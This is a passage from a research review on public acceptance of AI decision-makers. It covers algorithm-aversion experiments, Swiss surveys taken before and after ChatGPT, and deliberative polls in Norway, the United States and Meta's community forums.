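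Part of the gap between polls and choices may come from how much people know about the options. Poll respondents hear that AI would make a decision and must guess how well it would do so, while Schaap and colleagues' participants knew what each option offered. People can also favour AI in hypothetical choices when they know such details. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers* describes a survey in which people chose the algorithm 52.2% of the time, and cost, speed and accuracy strongly influenced their choices.

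### Winning and losing

People judge a decision partly by what they get out of it. In Chugunova and Luhan's experiment, participants saw how the human or the algorithm had divided the tokens, then rated how fair each decision was and how happy they were with it. Their ratings depended mainly on their material interest and their ideas of fairness. Two people in a pair could therefore disagree about the same decision because one gained the tokens that the other lost.

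According to a summary of the study by the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2022), participants considered any division fair if it followed some principle of fairness, even one they did not share. They reacted strongly against divisions that followed none, such as equalising what two people had earned by effort but leaving the winnings from the coin toss untouched. Thirteen percent of the algorithm's decisions were inconsistent in this way, compared with 3% of the human ones. The algorithm made a separate random draw for each type of earnings, so it could combine answers that no single person would have defended together.

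Although participants mostly chose the algorithm beforehand, they were slightly happier with a human's decision than with the algorithm's, even after Chugunova and Luhan took into account what each person had gained or lost and whether the decision was consistent. Neither measure is truer than the other, since the choice reflects which decision-maker people expect to treat them well and the rating reflects how they feel about what happened.

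If the result people get affects how fair they think a system is, its popularity will depend on how often it refuses them. A program that approves most small benefit claims will probably seem fairer to its users than one that rejects most asylum applications, even if both are equally accurate. The size of the effect may depend on the setting, however. Jabarian and Henkel sent their survey to some job applicants straight after the interview and to others after the final decision, when most would have learned they were rejected. The two groups gave similar answers. This is only weak evidence that rejection did not make applicants' views more negative, because those who felt badly treated may have ignored the survey.

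### What a choice does not show

People's choices are evidence about the options they were offered. Jabarian and Henkel's applicants could choose an AI or a human interviewer, but not whether an AI or a human made the hiring decision, so the 78% doesn't show which they would prefer for that. Avery and colleagues' applicants could not choose who judged them and could only stay or leave. Calvin Alexander, who was denied a parole hearing because of a risk score, could not choose his judge or leave. If Louisiana let prisoners choose between the score and the board, many with a low score would presumably choose the score, and many with a moderate one would choose the board. Their choices would show which option each expected to lead to release, but little about whether they considered either legitimate.

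People also accept things because they would lose too much by refusing. The jobs in the Philippines paid between $280 and $435 a month, while the minimum wage ranged from $125 to $260 depending on the area. About 5% of applicants who got the AI interviewer ended the call because they were unwilling to talk to it, but some of those who stayed may have disliked it as much and needed the job more. Applicants accepted about 92% of offers after AI interviews and 94% after human ones. The similar rates don't show that applicants were content with the procedure, since few people would turn down a good wage to protest an interview that is already over.

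Researchers could measure how strongly applicants prefer a human interviewer by varying how long they must wait for one. An employer could offer some applicants an AI or a human interview at the same hour, and others an AI interview now or a human one in three days. If the share choosing the human barely fell when it meant waiting, the preference would be strong. In Jabarian and Henkel's data, the typical difference in waiting time was modest. Among online applicants who were eventually hired, the median wait for an interview was about 8 hours with the AI and 12 with a human. But recruiters took a median of 6.7 days to make an offer after an AI interview, compared with 2.6 days after their own interviews, so applicants who chose the AI to save time may well have waited longer overall.

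That example shows another weakness, since choices depend on beliefs that may be wrong. In Avery and colleagues' experiment, the AI gave women higher scores than the human recruiters did, and the share of women on a shortlist drawn from its scores would have been over 10 percentage points higher. The applicants couldn't have known this. A woman who avoided the AI because she expected bias would have acted on a reasonable fear but against her own interest. Her choice would look like a dislike of AI, although better information might have changed it.

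People who choose AI also differ from those who don't. Applicants who picked the AI interviewer scored lower on the language test (3.14 out of 6, compared with 3.37) and on the analytical test (47.5 out of 100, compared with 49.8). Perhaps weaker applicants expected a machine to be less judgmental. A firm that let everyone choose and then compared the results would mistake this difference between applicants for a difference between interviewers, so Jabarian and Henkel drew their main conclusions from the groups that had no choice. Any claim about acceptance based on a service's users has the same problem, because the people most opposed to the service may never sign up.

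Finally, people's choices for themselves don't show what rules they would support for everyone. An applicant can choose the AI interviewer because it can call tonight and still think every employer should have to offer a human. About 2,800 people, or 22%, chose a human interviewer, and they would lose that option if a firm switched entirely to AI based on the majority's choice.

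## How experience changes acceptance

Polls and experiments usually record people's answers once, often before those people have seen much of what AI does. Experience can change the answers, but the direction depends on the kind of experience. Watching an algorithm succeed and fail many times at one task can make people rely on it more or less, depending on what they see. People who use AI accept it more than people who don't. People also live through the spread of AI in society, whether or not they use it themselves. The Swiss public accepted AI less in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, than in 2022.

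### Watching an algorithm over many rounds

Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw a model err during practice and then bet only once, which left open whether confidence recovers with longer use. In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021) had 143 students in Germany make 40 forecasts in a row. Each time, students either predicted whether a share price would rise or fall themselves or let an algorithm do it, and earned 50 cents if the prediction was right.

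The students knew from the start that the algorithm was right 70% of the time. They also knew the formula behind the price, including the random shocks that caused the algorithm's mistakes. The price rose and fell in no predictable order, so intuition was right only about half the time. Delegating all 40 forecasts to the algorithm would earn about €14 on average, while guessing would earn about €10. After each round, students saw the new price, their earnings so far, and what they would have earned by always delegating.

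The students chose the algorithm in 25% of the first five rounds, 42% of the next five and 46% of the five after that. In the second half of the experiment, the share levelled off at 51%. They still rejected the algorithm about half the time, although they knew it was better than guessing. Skill explains little of this, because only five students consistently worked out the forecasts from the formula themselves. The 51% average could mean that about half the students always delegated or that every student delegated about half the time.

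Every student got feedback, so there is no comparison group to show how much of the increase the feedback caused. Some students may have delegated more because they were bored and delegating took less effort. But boredom would probably have kept pushing the share up in the second half, and the share stayed flat.

These students probably grew more willing to use the algorithm partly because they saw a running comparison of earnings. Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 participants, who grew less willing, saw individual errors and had to work out for themselves who was more accurate overall. *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts* (Harvey and De Baets, 2024) supports this explanation. In its second experiment, telling people how accurate the human and algorithmic forecasts were could eliminate the effects of feedback.

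Harvey and De Baets also explain an inconsistency in earlier research. When people forecast something from separate facts, such as a student's grades from test scores, feedback on results made them less willing to use the algorithm. When they forecast a quantity from its own past values, feedback seemed to have the opposite effect. But researchers had asked people to choose a forecaster in the first kind of task and had given them advice to use in the second. When Harvey and De Baets asked people to choose in both, the difference disappeared. A person can refuse to hand a decision to an algorithm that has made mistakes and still take its advice into account.

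### Algorithms that visibly improve

People may judge an algorithm's mistakes harshly because they expect it to repeat them. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants strongly believed that humans were much better than algorithms at learning from mistakes. Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020) tested in *Watch Me Improve* whether seeing an algorithm improve would change how people treat it.

The 452 online participants estimated how many calls a call centre would receive on a given day, using six facts such as the day of the week and recent sales. They completed eight practice rounds and then a ninth that determined a bonus. In the ninth, they received advice from either "prediction software" or an "industry expert" and could revise their estimate. One group had not seen the adviser's estimates before. Another had seen them during the practice rounds, with errors that stayed at around 5.5%. A third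 had seen errors that shrank from 12% to 4.5%. The table gives the average weight of advice, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (fully adopted).

| Adviser | Not seen before | Seen making steady errors | Seen making shrinking errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction software | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Industry expert | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the software make steady errors nearly halved the weight people gave it, and seeing it improve reversed most of that drop. The improving version was less accurate over the eight rounds, with an average error of 6.3%, and both versions had the same error in the last round, so participants must have responded to the trend. That is reasonable, since a forecaster whose errors are shrinking may do even better next time.

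The results for the expert are less clear. Steady errors did not lower the weight people gave the expert's advice, which suggests they forgave a human more easily. After steady errors, people gave the expert's advice more weight than the software's (0.64 against 0.40), but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and each group had only 68 to 89 people. People who had not seen either adviser before gave the software's advice more weight, but that difference was not reliable either.

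Telling people that an algorithm learns can also make them more willing to use it. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five paid studies with 1,167 participants, on financial and healthcare tasks, in which people used algorithms more when the algorithms were labeled "learning". If people respond to the label alone, a company could raise acceptance without improving its product.

### Streaks of success and failure

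In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed everyone the same results but attributed them to different sources. This separated the forecaster's identity from the quality of the forecasts, which vary together in a real track record. They recruited 900 people online and analysed the responses of 810. Each participant saw 24 sequences of eight successes and failures and decided each time whether to count on the next result being a success. One group was told that the results came from an AI model predicting share prices, another from a person making the same kind of prediction, and a third from dice.

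Participants reacted to the AI's record much as they did to a person's. They were 56 percentage points more likely to count on the AI after a mostly successful sequence than after a mostly unsuccessful one, compared with 61 points for the human and 30 for the dice. A simple comparison of the averages showed no reliable difference between the AI and the human, but a more detailed statistical model showed a reliable one, with slightly stronger reactions to the human's record. In that model, people were also a little more willing to count on the AI than on the human after mostly failures, the opposite of what algorithm aversion predicts.

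When successes came late in the sequence, participants became less likely to expect another from the dice, as if a failure were due. Late successes also made people less likely to count on the AI, but this effect was much smaller, and it did not differ reliably between the AI and the human.

Herold and colleagues then told participants how many of their 24 guesses had been right and let them choose an AI or a human forecaster for one last paid guess. The researchers had arranged the correct answers so that the most common way of guessing worked well in some groups and badly in others. The table shows how many chose the AI.

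| Results that participants had watched | Group set up to do badly | Group set up to do well |
|---|---|---|
| AI's | 47% | 65% |
| Human's | 88% | 75% |
| Dice | 84% | 79% |

Good feedback on their own guesses about a forecaster made people more likely to stay with it. Among people who had watched the AI, 65% stayed after good feedback and 47% after bad. Among those who had watched a human, 25% and 12% stayed. The effect of feedback did not differ reliably between AI and human. Because the feedback concerned participants' guesses, it is only an indirect test of how people respond when an AI serves them well or badly.

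The dice group is the baseline, since its members had seen neither forecaster's record. About 82% of them chose the AI, compared with about 57% of those who had watched the AI's results. Seeing the AI's record seems to have made people less willing to choose it, even those who had done well. The record was poor, with exactly as many failures as successes across the 24 sequences. Nearly everyone who had watched a human with the same record switched to the AI. Watching the human may have put people off choosing a human just as much, but so few in the dice group chose one that the share had little room to fall.

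Herold and colleagues' participants treated AI failures much like human ones, while Berger and colleagues' participants seemed to punish the software more. The two teams measured different things, one a belief and the other a behaviour. People can expect an AI to be right as often as a person and still not follow its advice. The five years between the studies may matter too. People who expected software to be perfect in 2020 had probably seen a chatbot make a mistake by 2025, so another error would disappoint them less, though neither study can test this.

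### What people should learn from results

Experience with a poor algorithm ought to make people use it less. *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it* (Tse, Hanaki and Mao, 2024) compared reliance on better and worse algorithms in a share-price experiment. Participants saw the algorithm's forecast and then made their own decisions. Those with little experience of the task relied about equally on the good and the bad algorithm.

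Experienced participants in that study relied less on the algorithm than inexperienced ones. This appears to conflict with the increase that Filiz and colleagues found, but practice can either show people that the algorithm beats their intuition, as the running total did, or make them more confident in their own forecasts. The national security professionals in Logg and colleagues' study, who gave little weight to any advice, may have been an extreme case of such confidence.

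Outside the laboratory, people rarely get the comparison that the students saw on their screens. In a press release published by the German science news service idw, the researcher de Véricourt argues that people may override algorithms not only out of mistrust but also because they haven't learned to use them well, which can happen when their only feedback is whether the predictions were correct. Louisiana's parole board has a worse version of this problem. It never learns whether the people it kept in prison would have reoffended, so a board member could use the score for ten years and still have less basis for judging it than a student had after ten minutes.

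### Using AI in daily life

People who use AI more tend to accept it more. Participants in the survey by Eriksson and colleagues reported how much experience they had with AI in general and with each of the 12 items they rated. Those with more general experience were more accepting, with a correlation of 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.30). The square of this correlation is about 0.05, so general experience accounts for only about 5% of the differences in overall acceptance between people.

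Experience with a particular use of AI correlated more strongly with acceptance of that use. The median correlation was 0.34 across the 40 personal uses and 0.21 across the 40 uses by organisations. The higher figure for personal uses is not surprising, because one of the statements that measured experience was "I personally do this". Few people regularly do something they consider unacceptable, so that statement partly measures approval.

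The correlation for organisations is more informative about the effect of experience, because a customer doesn't decide whether a helpline uses AI, and an employee usually doesn't decide whether software writes the work schedule. If the correlation arose only because people who already liked AI chose to use it, it should largely disappear here, and it doesn't. Customer service without human involvement was one of the five items people had most experience with, and its average rating was well above neutral.

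But some of the reported experience can't be real. On a scale from 1 to 5, average experience was 1.25 for AI that decides on nuclear launches and 1.20 for a robot that delivers babies. A few participants probably misread the statement or tended to agree with whatever they saw. If the same people also gave high ratings for acceptability, their answers would create a correlation even if experience had no effect.

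Even if people answer carefully, a single survey can show that those who use AI are more accepting of it, but not why. Using AI may make people more accepting, perhaps because it turns out to be more useful or less risky than they expected. People who already accept AI may be more likely to use it. Or something else, such as an office job or an optimistic temperament, may lead to both.

Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of a particular use of AI saw it as more beneficial and less risky, dishonest and unnatural. On average, the five moral qualities statistically accounted for 43.9% of the link between experience and acceptance. Experience may have changed how people saw AI and therefore how they judged it, but the findings fit equally well if people who already saw benefits and few dangers were the first to try it.

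There is better evidence that acceptance leads to use than that use leads to acceptance. De Mello and colleagues found that people with moral objections to AI tended to use it less months later. The objections came first, so the later use can't have caused them. At least part of the correlation between use and acceptance probably arises because people avoid what they already dislike.

### How driverless taxis could settle the question

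Driverless taxis are a good test case because ordinary people can ride in them and many start out opposed. Nearly everyone in the survey by Eriksson and colleagues called cars without a human on board risky. Aversion was also strongest for transport in the consumer experiments that Zehnle and colleagues pooled. Their published output, *Descriptive Statistics*, gives an average *d* of −0.80, though from only seven effect sizes.

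If a poll found riders more comfortable with driverless taxis than other people, that would be weak evidence that riding made them more comfortable, because nervous people seldom book a first ride. A taxi company's satisfaction survey would be even weaker evidence, because people who disliked their first ride are unlikely to keep riding.

Comparing cities with and without the service avoids part of the problem, since residents encounter the cars in traffic whether or not they ride in them. But companies have good reason to launch in places that will welcome them. Surveying the same residents before and after a launch would be better. Their opinions could still shift for other reasons, such as a crash in the news, so the researchers would also need to survey residents of a similar city without the service at the same times.

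The strongest design would offer free driverless taxi rides to a random half of a group of residents and later ask everyone what they think of the taxis. The researchers would have to compare everyone who got the offer, including those who turned it down, with everyone who didn't. If they counted only the people who took a ride, they would again be comparing brave residents with a mixture of brave and nervous ones. A gap between the full groups would show that the offer had changed minds, but only about driverless taxis. People who come to accept the taxis may still oppose AI judges as much as before.

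Eriksson and colleagues suggest that acceptance and experience could reinforce each other, as people use what they find acceptable and then accept it more. Items with more reported experience were also rated more acceptable, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.73. This loop could work for groceries and office software, but it seems unlikely to start for sentencing or parole, because nobody tries those out of curiosity. Defendants would be the ones to experience an AI judge, and whether they became more accepting would probably depend a good deal on the verdict.

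### Living through the arrival of ChatGPT

People's views of AI can change without any of this, simply because AI has become part of public life. Baumann and colleagues surveyed 1,514 people in Switzerland in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They asked both groups about the same seven decisions: detecting fake news, setting insurance premiums, granting loans, diagnosing illness, choosing applicants for interview, ending a therapy and releasing prisoners. The table shows the share of all answers across the seven decisions, leaving out "I don't know".

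| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| **How acceptable is it for AI to decide?** | | |
| Not acceptable at all | 23.87% | 30.09% |
| Rather not acceptable | 23.38% | 22.03% |
| Neutral | 15.10% | 15.69% |
| Rather acceptable | 22.70% | 21.05% |
| Definitely acceptable | 13.07% | 10.47% |
| **Who should decide?** | | |
| AI only | 7.90% | 6.67% |
| AI decision with human oversight | 29.98% | 26.07% |
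| Human decision with AI advice | 42.08% | 40.61% |
| Human only | 18.04% | 25.52% |

The share of ratings expressing the strongest rejection rose by 6 percentage points, and the total share of negative ratings rose by about 5, from 47% to 52%. Demand for human-only decisions rose more, by 7.5 points. Most of that increase came from a drop in support for AI deciding under human oversight, while support for AI as an adviser barely fell.

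Baumann and colleagues found a statistically significant fall in acceptance for either four or five of the seven decisions. The caption of their chart gives four, but the text discussing the chart gives five. Four is the safer figure, because the text may have repeated another count by mistake. Five is also the number of decisions for which demand for human control rose significantly, and the number for which acceptance fell significantly among women. The share of people who found AI "definitely acceptable" fell for all seven.

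The two waves also used separate samples, each recruited by the survey company to match the Swiss population in age, gender and language region. The answers were anonymous, and the researchers compared the waves as independent groups. The results therefore describe the public as a whole and can't show how many people changed their minds. A net rise of 6 points in total rejection could mean that 6% of people adopted that position and nobody abandoned it, or that 20% adopted it and 14% abandoned it.

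The level of acceptance changed much more than the ranking of the decisions. Prisoner release, ending a therapy and hiring were the least accepted in both years, and detecting fake news was among the most accepted.

### Which groups changed

People with less formal education accounted for much of the fall. For medical diagnosis, their average rating on the five-point scale dropped from 2.68 to 2.40, while university graduates' average hardly moved (2.97 to 2.92). The share of the less educated group who wanted only a human to make diagnoses rose from 17.6% in 2022 to 30.9% in 2023.

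Women and French speakers also became more sceptical about medical decisions. Women's rating of AI for ending a therapy fell from 2.13 to 1.83, and men's from 2.20 to 2.07. The share of French speakers who wanted a human alone to decide on ending a therapy rose from 30% to 56%, compared with a rise from 28% to 32% among German speakers. Baumann and colleagues often compare groups by noting that a fall was significant for one and not for the other, which does not establish that the two falls differ. The differences between men and women are small enough for this to matter, but the gap between French and German speakers is far larger.

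By the second wave, 45% of respondents had tried ChatGPT, and 15% used it regularly. Acceptance still fell, though it might have fallen further without this rapid spread. Trying a chatbot teaches people little about how well software assesses a prisoner or a loan applicant, and it may teach them that a fluent answer can be wrong. Respondents' ratings of their own familiarity with digital terms such as "phishing" did not reliably predict overall acceptance in either year, which suggests that familiarity with technology alone does not make people more accepting.

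### Why consumer experiments point the other way

Consumer research seems to contradict the Swiss result. *Not all AI is created equal* reports that resistance to AI has weakened over two decades and approached zero in the most recent years. The table shows the trend by publication period. As before, a negative *d* means people preferred the human.

| Published | Effect sizes | Average *d* | Beliefs, such as competence | Feelings | Behaviour |
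|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | 14 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | 29 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | No estimate |
| 2015–2019 | 97 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| 2020–2023 | 300 | −0.12 | +0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

Overall aversion to AI was no weaker in 2015–2019 than before 2010, then shrank sharply. People's opinion of AI's abilities improved more steadily. By the last period they judged it about as competent as a human, but they still liked it less and chose it less often.

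Timing explains much of the contradiction. *Descriptive Statistics* labels the last period 2020–2025, but the newest publication in the data is from 2023. Papers appear months or years after their experiments, which means few of these experiments can have taken place after ChatGPT's release. An article by Esade, the business school of one of the study's authors, also titled *Not all AI is created equal*, says resistance has declined "especially since 2022", when tools like ChatGPT appeared, but the data don't extend far enough past that year to support the claim. The improvement in the experiments happened mostly before the Swiss fall, so aversion could have weakened for years and then partly returned.

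The measures also differ, since most of the consumer figures compare AI with a human, while the Swiss acceptance question concerns AI alone. If people rated AI 3.0 and human experts 3.5 in one year, then 2.8 and 3.1 in the next, acceptance of AI would have fallen although the gap had narrowed. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because the Swiss question about who should decide also compares AI with humans, and preference for humans grew.

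The Swiss answers are more negative than the consumer results because they concern different decisions. Operations and management tasks, which provoked little aversion (−0.12), make up 38% of the consumer effect sizes, while legal and public safety decisions (−0.45) make up 6%. The Swiss list includes prisoner release but no routine business tasks. Respondents judged the same seven decisions in both years, so a changing mix of decisions can't have made their answers more negative over time. A changing mix could have affected the consumer trend, if later researchers happened to study more of the tasks for which people welcome AI.

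Who took part probably matters more. Participants in the consumer studies were 34 on average, compared with about 50 in the Swiss survey, and 58% of the effect sizes came from online samples. Age doesn't seem to be the reason, since it did not predict aversion in the consumer data. In Switzerland, people aged 40 to 64 were less accepting than younger people in 2022, but the difference had nearly vanished by 2023. Education is a more likely explanation. Many psychology experiments recruit students, and university graduates were the Swiss group whose views hardly changed. A researcher who studied only people like them could easily have missed the fall in acceptance.

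### A different idea of AI, or more news about it

None of that explains why the Swiss became less accepting. People may have come to understand the word "AI" differently. In both years, respondents first read the same definition, which listed voice assistants, self-driving cars, shopping recommendations and facial recognition, excluded the superhuman machines in films, and did not mention chatbots. Someone asked about AI in lending might have pictured a calculation in 2022 and a chatbot assessing their finances in 2023. Baumann and colleagues suggest that public ideas of AI may have shifted, and concede that they can't be sure the definition gave everyone the same picture.

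Over 96% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT, but acceptance fell much more in some groups than in others. A changed picture of AI could explain the whole fall only if different groups formed different pictures, for example because graduates used ChatGPT at work while others mainly read about it.

News coverage could explain that difference. The share of Swiss news articles that mention AI tripled over the period, and Baumann and colleagues suggest that stories about bias and invented answers made people more sceptical. French and German speakers in Switzerland largely follow different media, which could be why their views on medical AI moved apart. But the researchers counted the articles without analysing their content, so this remains a plausible guess. It could be tested by checking whether French-language outlets published more negative stories about AI in medicine. If they did not,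 differences in healthcare or in trust in doctors would become more likely explanations.

The Swiss may also have become better informed, not just more worried. The share who answered "I don't know" on acceptability fell from 1.9% to 0.7%. This drop is too small to explain the rise in rejection, but it suggests that a few more people had formed a view.

The public did not become more accepting of AI decisions in these 17 months, even though AI improved. This is evidence against the idea that most objections are doubts about performance, which should fade as the technology improves. But the improvement people could see was in writing and conversation, and they had little chance to see whether AI had become better at judging prisoners or ending therapies. People also saw more mistakes as they saw more of AI. It is easy to take a mistake in a chat as a sign of how an unrelated system would handle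 a loan, but it is a poor guide.

Resistance to AI approached zero in the consumer experiments, but American polls from 2026 give no sign that this has happened among the general public. In the Rutgers survey of July 2026, about half wanted no AI at all in decisions such as hiring and parole. In Switzerland in 2023, about 40% wanted only humans to decide on diagnosis, hiring, therapy and prisoner release. The countries and the question wording differ, so the gap between the two figures is not evidence of a trend. Still, the figures suggest that widespread use of chatbots has not led most people to accept AI as the decision-maker in cases like these.

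## What people think after learning and discussion

Many people who answer surveys about AI have had little chance to learn how a program would assess a prisoner or a patient. Someone who has never thought about AI and parole can still answer a question about it, and researchers can't tell that answer from a considered one.

An informed preference is what a person wants after learning the relevant facts, hearing good arguments on each side and having time to weigh them. Learning can make people more or less willing to accept a decision made by AI. A voter in Louisiana might become more favorable to the parole score after hearing that human boards are inconsistent, then less favorable after hearing about Calvin Alexander.

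Researchers measure informed preferences mainly with deliberative polls, which survey a sample of the public before and after participants receive a briefing, discuss the issue in small groups and question experts. James Fishkin, a political scientist who directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, developed the method in the 1980s. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reports that the lab has run more than 150 of these polls.

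### How a deliberative poll works

The online version, which *Beyond Polarization* (2026) describes, has six steps:

1. **Recruitment.** Polling firms recruit people who resemble the population, and the organisers pay them for their time.
2. **First survey.** Everyone rates a set of proposals. The organisers then randomly assign people to deliberate or to join a control group.
3. **Briefing.** The deliberators receive materials that set out the arguments for and against each proposal.
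4. **Small groups.** Random groups of about 5 to 12 people discuss the proposals by video. Software manages the queue, and each speaker has up to 45 seconds before the next person's turn.
5. **Experts.** Each group drafts and ranks questions, which a panel of experts answers in a session for all the groups.
6. **Second survey.** Everyone rates the same proposals again, including the control group, whose members did nothing in between.

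Because outside news can also change opinions, researchers subtract the controls' change from the deliberators' change, a calculation known as difference-in-differences:

effect = (deliberators after − deliberators before) − (controls after − controls before)

The result is the effect of the whole event. It can't show whether the briefing, the other participants or the experts changed people's minds.

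### Norway: more support, even for parole

Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, ran a deliberative poll on three decisions by the Norwegian authorities: who gets parole, where refugees settle, and, at the welfare agency NAV, which people on sick leave should attend a meeting about returning to work.

According to the supplement to *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), the deliberation events took place in June and September 2022. After a discussion, each group voted for two questions, and a moderator put the most popular ones from all the groups to the experts. The groups then repeated the cycle with new points to discuss. There were 118 people who deliberated and 89 who served as controls. Everyone rated how strongly they supported opening up the use of AI for each decision, from 1 ("oppose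 very strongly") to 7 ("support very strongly"), where 4 is neutral.

| Decision | Deliberators before | Deliberators after | Controls before | Controls after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parole | 3.58 | 4.49 | 3.49 | 3.42 | +0.97 |
| Settling refugees | 4.28 | 5.22 | 4.19 | 4.26 | +0.88 |
| Sick-leave meetings | 4.32 | 5.17 | 4.00 | 4.06 | +0.80 |

For parole, with one more decimal place, the calculation is:

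(4.487 − 3.583) − (3.424 − 3.494) = 0.904 − (−0.070) = 0.974

The event raised support for AI in parole by nearly a full point, or about 0.6 of a standard deviation. The average moved from the opposing side of the scale to the supporting side, though parole remained the least popular of the three uses. A regression in the supplement puts the effect on parole at 1.00, and its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 1.6. (The parole and refugee columns in that regression table seem to carry each other's labels. The one headed "Refugee" starts at 3.5, which is where the controls started on parole.)

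This is a large change for one day, and in the opposite direction from the change in Switzerland between 2022 and 2023. The Norwegians had balanced materials and could question experts, while the Swiss had 17 months of news coverage. If that coverage did make the Swiss more sceptical, the contrast suggests that the kind of information people get about AI affects their views more than the amount.

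However, the Norwegian question doesn't specify the level of human control. "Opening up" AI for parole decisions could mean that the board weighs an AI score or that the score decides the case. Some participants may have arrived thinking that AI would decide who gets parole, then learned that an official would use it as an aid. Their ratings would rise even though they were no more willing to let AI decide. Asking participants to choose among the four levels of control before and after would have shown whether this happened.

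Arnesen and colleagues link the rise in support to what participants learned, but they relied on participants to rate their own knowledge of AI. These ratings improved by 0.39 on a five-point scale, from roughly midway between "little" and "somewhat good" to just short of "somewhat good", while the control group's hardly changed. At least one participant claimed very good knowledge of AI before the event, and nobody did afterwards. Because the researchers randomised only who attended, the experiment shows that the event raised both self-rated knowledge and support, but not that learning caused the rise in support. Support could also have risen because the experts seemed trustworthy, or because people tend to agree with a group they have spent a pleasant day with.

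The participants were also unusual. The researchers recruited 207 people from a random sample of 24,001 Norwegians, less than 1%. Of those who took part, 61% had higher education, compared with 36% of those who did not, and 81% had voted in the 2021 election, compared with 69%. Weighting the answers by age, gender and county made essentially no difference to the results, but those weights don't correct for education. That could matter, because the Swiss results differed by education.

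### The American deliberation on automated decisions

*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes the closest American counterpart, held in October 2025. In it, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in Colorado's Consumer AI Act, which covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions but not generative AI. They discussed the use of AI in work, health care and housing; consumers' rights; and the legal duties of companies that build or use such systems. The control groups had 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado.

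The Colorado sample, with 52 people, is too small to detect anything but large differences. If half of them support a proposal, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, compared with 7 for the national sample. Colorado residents might well differ from other Americans after a public debate about their own state's law, but a 10-point gap between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

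### Warmer views of AI, firmer limits on it

The largest series of deliberative polls on AI is the Meta Community Forums, which the Stanford lab runs with Meta. They have mostly been about AI products rather than decisions by courts or employers. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers the October 2023 forum, in which 1,545 people in four countries discussed how chatbots should behave, with a control group of 1,108. The 2024 forum was about AI agents. In November 2025, 319 Americans discussed AI wearables, mainly glasses that can record and interpret what the wearer sees.

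Participants in each forum said whether AI had positive effects on their everyday life, work and personal life. The figures below combine the three answers and come from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's report on the 2025 forum.

| Year | Country | Positive before | Positive after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| 2023 | Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| 2023 | Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% |
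| 2023 | United States | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| 2024 | Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% |
| 2024 | Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% |
| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% |
| 2024 | India | 71.3% | 83.1% |
| 2024 | South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% |
| 2025 | United States | 38.2% | 47.2% |

Views became more positive in all ten cases, although the gain in South Africa was tiny. In the United States, the share with positive views before the forum fell by 11.6 points between 2023 and 2025. Americans who had just spent a weekend learning about AI in 2025 were still less positive than Americans about to start in 2023. The forums had different topics and the 2023 questions concerned generative AI, so part of the fall may be due to the different questions. The table has no figures for the control groups.

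In 2023, the statement that gained the most agreement was that chatbots replicate the biases in their training data. Agreement rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States. Participants could evidently learn about this flaw and still come away with a better view of AI.

Nor did it make people want AI to act alone. The 2025 participants rated three ways in which AI glasses could work:

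| What the glasses would do | Support before | Support after | Opposition before | Opposition after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always watch, and decide alone when to record | 18.2% | 16.0% | 54.7% | 72.7% |
| Decide what to record, but ask permission first | 41.3% | 46.0% | 29.4% | 32.9% |
| Watch and record only as the wearer directs | 72.5% | 85.5% | 8.5% | 3.4% |

Opposition to glasses that record on their own rose by 18 points. On net, 9.4 of those points came from people who had given no opinion, 6.4 from the middle of the scale and only 2.2 from supporters. Discussion seems to have led undecided people to form a view more often than it changed anyone's mind. Many of them worried about bystanders who had not agreed to be recorded, although participants made exceptions for emergencies and for wearers with disabilities. Support for having no rules on using the glasses in public also fell,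 from 35.8% to 24.3%.

So the same people became more positive about AI and more opposed to AI that acts without asking. The Norwegian result fits this if participants pictured AI as an aid to officials, but the data don't confirm that they did. The two subjects are also very different, because wearers lose little by controlling the glasses themselves, while a parole board may make worse decisions without AI.

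Participants in a November 2025 forum on AI agents made a similar distinction. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that the 503 participants, from the United States and India, favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were open to the riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. Many people in ordinary polls also asked for a final say over what an agent does, so the forum's result on this point was not surprising. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, participants also consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

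National differences remained after discussion. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that in the wearables forum, American participants wanted individuals to decide how to use the glasses in public, while Indian participants slightly preferred that the government decide. This suggests that some disagreement about AI comes from values and circumstances rather than ignorance.

### How informed participants become

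Participants' knowledge of AI improved unevenly over the 2025 forum's weekend of discussion, according to a multiple-choice test. The share who could identify a correct description of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) rose from 51% to 79%, and the share who could do so for "hallucinations" (false statements that language models produce) rose from 38% to 55%. The share who knew how AI models learn rose less, from 40% to 47%, and the share who knew what kind of data language models use barely changed, from 12% to 13%.

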